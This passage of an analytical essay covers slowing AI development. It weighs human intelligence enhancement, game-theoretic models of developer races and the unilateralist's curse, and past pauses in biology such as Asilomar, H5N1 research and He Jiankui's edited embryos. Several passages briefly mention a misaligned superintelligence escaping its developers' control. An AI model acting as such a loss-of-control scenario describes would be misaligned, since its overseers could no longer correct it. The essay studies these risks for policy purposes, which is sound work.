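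Benson-Tilsen doesn't want to wait for a shutdown. He doubts that anyone can be confident that AI able to take over will arrive within 15 years. Current models need far more examples than people do to learn something, and he thinks they acquired most of their abilities by imitating huge amounts of human work. If so, their rapid improvement is weak evidence that researchers have found the ideas needed for a mind that can produce new concepts. He isn't persuaded by the growing role of AI in AI research either, because he expects it to speed up coding more than the discovery of such ideas.

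Even on fairly short forecasts, he calculates, hastening enhancement has some value. Suppose that smarter people would find a lasting way to prevent disaster in year 50, and that investment today would bring this forward to year 40. The investment then makes a difference only if dangerous AI would have arrived between those years. If h is the chance that it arrives in any given year, the probability of this is

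(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

| Chance of arrival each year | No dangerous AI by year 40 | No dangerous AI by year 50 | Risk avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29.6% | 21.8% | 7.8 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

Benson-Tilsen gives the 5% and 10% cases. At 20% a year, the benefit almost disappears. But someone who expects AI soon may also think it could take a very long time if it doesn't come soon. With an 80% chance of arrival in the first 15 years and 3% a year after that, finding the solution ten years earlier would still avoid about 2.5 percentage points of risk. The calculation's weakest assumption is that augmented people would find a solution at all. If the chance of that were one in five, the benefit would fall to about half a point.

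The timing is uncertain too. One reader guessed that strong enhancement would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see a lightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting larger changes. Enhancing adults would avoid this wait, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to do it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such an effort, he expects adult enhancement to take decades. Geneticists can learn from huge numbers of people who already carry different variants, but researchers who try a new treatment on one adult brain might wait a year for a single result. They can't learn much from animals either, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to people.

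### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Some of the new geniuses would probably work on dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen answers this objection in the first essay with a reversal test. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that it's implausible that today's level is the best one, so more intelligence should help. The first claim is debatable, since people who weren't intelligent enough to design computer chips would face no danger from AI. In his second essay, he raises another objection, that existing institutions have adapted to people's current abilities and might fail if those abilities changed quickly.

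His better argument is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing exactly where to cut and what to do afterwards. He thinks AI is similar, and that a mistake with superintelligence might leave no second chance, so people would have to get it right by thinking rather than by trial and error. He also hopes that smarter researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. If people who were obviously cleverer than today's developers nearly all warned against superintelligence, the developers would find it harder to dismiss their critics as not understanding the technology.

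The second essay gives reasons why enhancement might speed up work on AI capabilities more than alignment research or regulation. People who try to make AI more capable can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, so they could make good use of almost any number of clever colleagues. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, offers fewer useful experiments, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it depends more on patience, humility and careful thought. Companies also pay well for work on capabilities. Regulation would hardly speed up, because legislators who won't themselves be enhanced need time to understand the danger, and industry lobbyists would be working against them.

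Speeding up alignment research and dangerous AI work equally would not be enough to solve alignment in time. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If smarter researchers doubled the pace of both, they would take 10 and 15 years, and the solution would still come too late. For it to come first, alignment research would have to speed up by more than 1.5 times the factor for the dangerous work. If an enforced halt stopped the dangerous work, any speed-up of alignment research would help, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares put the shutdown first.

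Benson-Tilsen expects AI to take a long time because researchers still lack a few very hard ideas. If he is right, a generation of geniuses might be what it takes to find them. He recognises this risk, and notes that such exploratory work needs little equipment and is much harder to regulate than giant training runs. Enhancement therefore looks most useful if a ban is holding dangerous AI back and people with the necessary ideas would respect it, and most harmful if AI is held back only because nobody has been clever enough to develop it.

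## Why is it hard for one developer to slow down?

Unless somebody enforces a halt, each AI developer decides for itself how fast to go. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its lead, while its rivals share any safety benefit. Whether developers can hold back despite this depends on how dangerous the technology is, how much the winner gains, and how much they can see of what the others are doing.

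### A game with two developers

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game between two players who each own ten units of wealth. Each chooses whether to build a powerful technology, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, and if both build, neither takes anything. In some versions, building may cause a disaster in which both players lose everything. The table gives one player's average result, assuming the chance of disaster is the same whether one player builds or both do.

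| | 10% chance of disaster | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

At 10%, building is your best choice whether or not your rival builds, since 7 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −10. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both end up with −2 when you could both have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of AI development to supporters of racing. At 50%, your best choice is to do what your rival does, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. At 95%, your best choice is never to build. With Grace's numbers, the best choice changes at 45% and again at 90%.

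In this game, a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival, which greatly understates how bad human extinction would be. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 units, mutual restraint would be stable once the risk reached about 8%, instead of 45%. But a player whose rival is already building should still build at any risk below 90%, because the rival's building already exposes both of them to the disaster. A worse disaster makes it easier to keep a promise not to build, but it doesn't stop a race that has already begun unless a second builder makes the disaster more likely.

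Each developer also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one developer puts the risk at 50% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will build, and the first should then build too.

Repeated play can make restraint stable even without any risk of disaster. Suppose both players hold back until one of them builds, and then both build in every later round. The cheater gains nine units once and loses one unit in each later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the players expect at least nine more rounds. If it takes two rounds to respond to cheating, they must expect about 18. But if the first win is decisive, there are no later rounds in which to punish the winner.

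Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading AI gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race or keep to the pace of safety research, which the paper calls pacing. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. If both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, both would be better off pacing when racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. They might still race if each expected the other to. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's progress, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

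### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer might accept a loss if slowing down made everyone much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this effect in a model of three equal AI companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

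In the starting scenario, each of three companies spends half of its computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule made all three choose the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One company slowing alone would therefore achieve about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

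The model also shows how much safety a company would want in return for waiting. Acting together, the companies would accept another month of delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A company racing alone would require

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the requirement is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The first term is three times r because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term, which is much larger, comes from competition for the prize.

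These figures illustrate the incentives and are not a forecast. Gan assumed the 50% research share and chose κ so that racing companies would pick that share. If the starting risk is 25%, the requirement falls to 1.7%. The conclusion that one company's restraint helps much less than a common rule seems more reliable than the 27% figure, because it follows from the other two companies continuing to race.

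### How much safety would teams give up to win?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

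A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters more in the race than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/µ. The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

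s = µ/(e·n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, and together they give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
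| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and a larger µ make the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak neglects safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team still wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to overtake it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, e. With e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

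This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, with no chance to bargain or respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and knowing about a rival's progress makes restraint easier. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy could prevent the trust that agreements need. Even in their model, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own if enmity and µ are both low.

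"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today companies publish test scores, and the leading companies' scores are close. In the paper's model, this is the dangerous case if the companies can't make agreements, because a developer with a small lead has little room to slow down for safety.

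### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could go ahead too often even if none of them wanted to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who care only about the common good and judge separately whether a project is safe. If the project is in fact harmful and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

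1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten careful developers each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For 20 developers it is 88%. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If all the developers relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

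Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may fail if sharing takes too long, if the information is itself dangerous, or if they still disagree afterwards.
- Each developer can correct its own estimate. A developer that is about to go ahead alone should ask why everyone else declined, and require a larger expected benefit. In one of their examples, the estimated benefit must be almost twice as large with four people as with two.
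- Developers can let the group decide, by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. Someone who can't contact the others can imagine the vote and follow the likely result.

In the example with ten developers, a vote would approve the harmful project only if at least six of them made the mistake, which has a chance of about 1 in 7,000. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to carry out a project excludes anyone who gave up the ability because they thought it was dangerous. The vote would then include companies still training frontier models, but not a company that had stopped because of the danger.

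The curse also works in reverse. If a moratorium needs everyone's consent, a single developer who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it.

Some critics deny that people should usually defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that much of what people now see as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. For AI, the size of the possible mistake matters more than how well acting alone has usually turned out, because society can survive many bad leaks in return for a few valuable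 ones but might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

### Is a race inevitable?

Grace wrote her essay because many people who worried about AI dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She thinks they imagine coordination as a worldwide agreement that everyone has a reason to break, but people often coordinate without any agreement. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because nobody expects to benefit from it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. Social disapproval could discourage others, and countries with similar interests might pass similar laws without a treaty.

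She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear power and human cloning, and concludes that economic pressure is weaker than most people assume. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would slow AI considerably, though she admits she has little evidence.

The comparison with sand is weak because companies earn large sums from AI long before any disaster. Grace acknowledges that building dangerous AI might benefit the people who decide to build it, if the harm comes later. Her argument is strongest against the claim that racing is always the best response to a rival who races.

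To test that claim, she built a model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability. In one example, unaligned AI carries a 7% risk of doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capability and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. If half the benefit of the other player's safety work reaches the rival, that player's best choice is to work only on safety and lose, because moving the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. If the rival ignored the safety work, the result could reverse.

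*Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions whether being first matters much. Edison, Benz and Ford became rich, but their countries didn't come to dominate the world, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. The essay compares AI to stealth bombers, since a country two years behind has a slightly worse version. The exception is a very fast takeoff, in which a rival six months ahead might suddenly have starships. But nobody would then have time to correct a misaligned AI between versions, so the winner would probably lose control of it.

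The essay concludes that people who expect ordinary progress needn't worry about winning, while people who expect a fast takeoff should worry about alignment. But an intermediate case, such as a takeoff lasting a year, might leave time to correct mistakes and still give a leader a large military advantage. The essay also accepts that even an ordinary technology could change the outcome of a badly timed war.

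It also assumes that a singularity would create so much wealth that almost any winner would share it. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity should then be close to zero. But a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or workers would share only if he wanted to, so people have some reason to fear a rival's victory.

### Should a careful developer stay ahead?

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that a careful developer should stay in the lead. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, they would rather a company that cares about alignment did it. A leader can also use its advantage to pause just before the most dangerous step, when safety researchers would have more advanced systems to study.

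The racing model supports part of this argument. When capabilities are public and e = 0.5, a team that is 0.5 ahead can choose full safety, while a team that is 0.1 ahead runs an 80% risk. But the lead has to last longer than the pause. Competitors have overtaken the best released model within weeks or months, so a company that stopped for half a year would probably lose its lead.

Trying to stay ahead might also make other developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also reacted to their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind in which an unsafe company earns 2.0 or 2.4 points a round and a safe one earns 0.6 or 1.0. The downside of unsafe development comes later, as a risk that grows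 with each unsafe choice. People playing for points don't face the consequences that a company's directors would, but both could plausibly be tempted to take risks to catch up.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. A race would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

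Racing by a careful company makes the world safer only if its better chance of winning lowers the risk of disaster by more than the tighter race raises it. Suppose the careful company's AI has a 10% risk of disaster and a careless company's AI has a 30% risk. If the careful company raises its chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the overall risk falls from 24% to 18%. If the tighter race adds six percentage points to both companies' risks, the overall risk returns to 24%, and if it adds more, the careful company has made the world less safe by trying to win.

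The company also has to be right about how careful it is. Companies that overestimate their own carefulness are the most likely to join the race, much as in the unilateralist's curse. As Grace points out, winning is pointless if the careful company can't make its AI safe enough to survive. The argument for racing is stronger for a developer that already has a long lead and a credible plan to use it for safety than for a new company that would bring the competitors closer together.

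### Which model fits which technology?

How hard it is to slow down depends a lot on what the winner gets. If the first developer wins permanent control, threats of later punishment are useless and a small lead can justify large risks. If followers can soon buy or copy the technology, slowing down mostly costs a developer some profit. In an extreme case of Gan's model, all companies immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. Nobody can get ahead, so the companies slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so the leader keeps part of its head start. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

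It also matters how much speed a developer gains by taking risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest in which each side either pauses at a safety level of 1 or races at 0.85. If the two sides are equally capable and only one races, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ))

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.72, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With σ = 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With σ = 1, it raises it to only 54%, which would hardly justify a serious risk of disaster.

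Advanced AI could endanger everyone, including the developer that wins the race to build it. This shared danger gives developers a reason to restrain themselves if they believe in it, but they disagree about how likely it is, and the most optimistic ones may keep the others racing. Developers can see one another's released models but not all of their internal ones.

Genetic enhancement resembles an arms race much less than AI development does. A country that waited ten years to adopt a strong method could watch the first children grow up elsewhere before any of them held power. If the method failed, it would mainly harm those children and their families rather than the country that waited. The unilateralist's curse describes genetic enhancement better, because many laboratories can edit an embryo and a single scientist was enough to produce the first edited babies. Training a frontier model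 takes far more money and computing power, so fewer developers can go ahead alone, but each of them has much more to gain.

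## What has voluntary restraint achieved in other technologies?

Biologists have agreed several times to stop research they thought might be dangerous, which is some evidence on whether competitors can hold back. Most of the pauses that have ended were short and were replaced by formal rules. Nearly everyone complied, but in gene editing a single scientist who didn't produced the outcome the others wanted to prevent.

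### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the course's teacher urged Berg to stop the experiment, because escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, gave up the experiment.

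Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, put frog DNA into bacteria together with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Their work suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture drugs and that dangerous genes could cross between species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type added genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying DNA. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

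The pause lasted seven months, and no violation came to light. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should make it as strict as the estimated risk requires. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The European Molecular Biology Organization had its own advisory committee from 1975 to 1980, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts.

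The pause did not stop preparations to make money from the technology. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, with Cohen and Boyer as inventors, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Commercial competition soon tested the new rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Yi finds little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the technology during this competition.

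*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is more favourable, saying that the Asilomar rules allowed decades of research without one documented public health incident. But the record would be the same if the experiments had been fairly safe all along, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 partly because scientists had come to think they were. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree to pause than that a pause prevented a disaster.

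### Influenza

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments could discuss the risks. They later extended it to a year. Nobody is known to have broken it, but the two teams published the results of their completed experiments during the pause.

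When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. The US government then adopted a special review for funding this kind of work.

The longer American pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, was less voluntary. The government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to stop too. It did this after several accidents in government laboratories, including one that might have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten. A new review process for risky proposals replaced the pause, and by 2019 the NIH had cleared work by Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding until a stricter policy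 was ready.

Compliance was easy to check in this case because the government knew which projects it was paying for. But the arrangement did not cover laboratories abroad or privately funded research.

### Heritable gene editing

The science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Laboratories could still edit embryos that nobody would implant. Their statement set no end date and named no institution to decide when its conditions were met.

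At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui said he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation that protects people, so it is unclear whether the twins are resistant. A third edited child was born the following year.

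Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003, but carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he had forged ethics documents. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans before the births, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. The norm was strong enough to bring condemnation afterwards, but the people who knew had no obvious place to report him. The punishment may have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature.

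The organisers of the 2018 summit called He Jiankui's work irresponsible, but said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a moratorium instead. Berg was one of them, 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA. They wanted governments to forbid pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its society broadly agreed. Governments did not adopt the plan as a joint commitment. A five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024, shortly before American startups began to show interest.

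In May 2025, three professional bodies called for a longer halt. Their proposal, published in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), is a ten-year worldwide moratorium on the clinical use of human germline editing. They also want stronger national laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who go ahead anyway, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislators.

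ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), issued that November in response to the companies, calls for a halt until there are safety data from several generations of monkeys, a compelling medical need and robust governance. This is a stronger demand than a ten-year wait. Monkeys take four or five years to mature, so ten years would be just long enough to see the grandchildren of edited monkeys if the experiments began at once. The other two conditions could take much longer to meet, or might never be met.

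The three bodies give up little themselves. The Alliance represents more than 400 organisations, including companies whose gene therapies treat patients without changing the DNA they pass on to their children. A scandal over edited babies could damage those companies, and embryo editing might eventually compete with some of their products. The three bodies' safety arguments may still be right, but they are asking other people to stop, whereas Berg and Fouchier paused their own work.

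The proposed penalties would also work better on academics than on companies, because university researchers need grants and journals, while a startup can rely on investors and paying parents. One founder has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who now works at a reproductive biotech company, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of a push towards clinical use until 2025, when several companies appeared.

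The evidence on safety is still mixed. The June 2026 embryo experiments that encouraged the companies also led *Chemical & Engineering News* to report, in a headline reproduced by ISCT, that base editing "fixes some mutations and creates others". In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call for at least ten years without clinical use. The three children from He Jiankui's experiments remain the only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos. National bans and unsolved technical problems probably explain this at least as well as voluntary restraint does.

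### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but organisms overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such a cell, concluded that nobody should build one. They warned that immune systems might not recognise it and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria could not attack it.

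*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the group that warned against creating mirror life believes no researcher is now trying to do so. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team with that goal. Since the warning, several American funders have said they will not pay for such work. Participants at a 2025 conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by February 2026 the major scientific bodies had not adopted one.

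The disagreement is mostly about earlier steps. Mirror proteins might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make them easier to manufacture but would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady wants at least a halt to research aimed directly at mirror life, and he considers such a halt uncontroversial. He would also prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell.

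Some scientists want more evidence of the danger. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Later simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Fady wants laboratories to test the immune response using mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

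Researchers have given up little so far by not making mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the bacteria seem to have no substantial benefits and are probably at least ten years away. The agreement has therefore not yet been tested by anyone who was able to build them and wanted to. They could arrive sooner than estimated, since the United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

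### Are these cases typical?

The research group AI Impacts has looked for larger temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three:

- Geoengineering. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year. Most climate scientists oppose even research on it, and environmental groups have stopped experiments.
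- Nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised construction costs about tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics rules and the boards that enforce them stood in the way.

In all three, much of the restraint came from people who would not have profited from the technology. AI Impacts thinks ethics boards and regulators can turn down technologies with large benefits partly because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. This makes restraint stable but sometimes harmful. Grace gives the example of strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s.

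It is unclear how tempted anyone was. An earlier vaccine might have saved the world trillions, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that money, and power companies don't earn money from cleaner air. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. By contrast, a company that edits embryos or trains AI models can charge its customers directly.

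The project is also subject to selection bias. It looks for examples of restraint and picks promising ones, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but nobody knows how many tempting but dangerous technologies people have seriously considered. If the total were 200, 160 cases would mean that people usually held back, but if it were 16,000, they would have held back only 1% of the time.

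Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that lists of technological restraint like his are probably too short, because people remember weapons that exist and forget those nobody built. He notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. But some of his examples may not be restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, although the poor batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. He accepts that the real motives are often hard to establish.

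Secret violations could also make restraint look more common than it is. The Soviet Union joined the convention against biological weapons that Joy admired and then ran a huge secret programme. Anyone counting successful agreements in 1980 would probably have included the convention.

### Which conditions went with success?

The biological cases differ in several ways that might explain how well restraint worked:

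| Case | Commercial value of the forbidden work | Who could do it | Would others notice a violation? | How easily could it resume? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Large, but years away | Many laboratories, mostly with public funding | Probably, once someone published | Very easily | No known violation in seven months |
| Influenza, 2012–13 | Small | A few dozen specialists | Probably, once someone published | Easily | No known violation in a year |
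| US influenza funding, 2014–17 | Small | Laboratories with NIH grants | Yes, the NIH controlled the money | Easily, with NIH approval | Held for three years, with exemptions |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Possibly large | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Often only after a birth | Easily, where the law allows it | One known violator and three children |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Small for the organism, larger for its parts | Nobody yet | Uncertain | Only after years of work | No known attempt |

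Restraint held best when the scientists who could do the forbidden work depended on public funders and wanted to publish, since they had little to gain from a secret experiment that no journal would print. He Jiankui also wanted to publish, but he expected the world to accept gene-edited babies once they were born. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) claims that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain motivated actors. His case fits that claim, but state-backed guidelines hadn't stopped him either.

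The same paper recommends binding vetoes at a point where someone can still intervene, just as nuclear inspectors control uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. For embryo editing, that point would be the transfer of an embryo to the womb. Fertility clinics are easier to license and inspect than every laboratory with gene-editing tools, although parents could still go abroad for the procedure.

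Restraint also seems easier when a technology has little commercial value. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The insulin race is consistent with this, but He Jiankui's experiment shows that ambition can be enough to overcome restraint even without an existing market.

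Scientists may find it easier to accept a pause that they can quickly end, and both Berg's and Fouchier's colleagues had a date or a conference to wait for. But a norm that suppresses research can also collapse quickly. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Nuclear power was harder to restart because countries that stopped building plants also stopped learning how to build them cheaply.

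The comparison is less fair because these pauses differ in length. If every pause had the same 10% chance of being violated each year, a seven-month pause would have a 94% chance of surviving, but an eleven-year norm would have only a 31% chance. The recombinant DNA pause could therefore have the better record only because it was shorter. A halt meant to keep AI or strong enhancement safe would probably have to last much longer than seven months.

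Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four conditions. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. If five randomly chosen pauses had all held, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, since at that rate all five would hold about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The actual evidence is weaker, because these cases are famous rather than randomly chosen and one of them failed.

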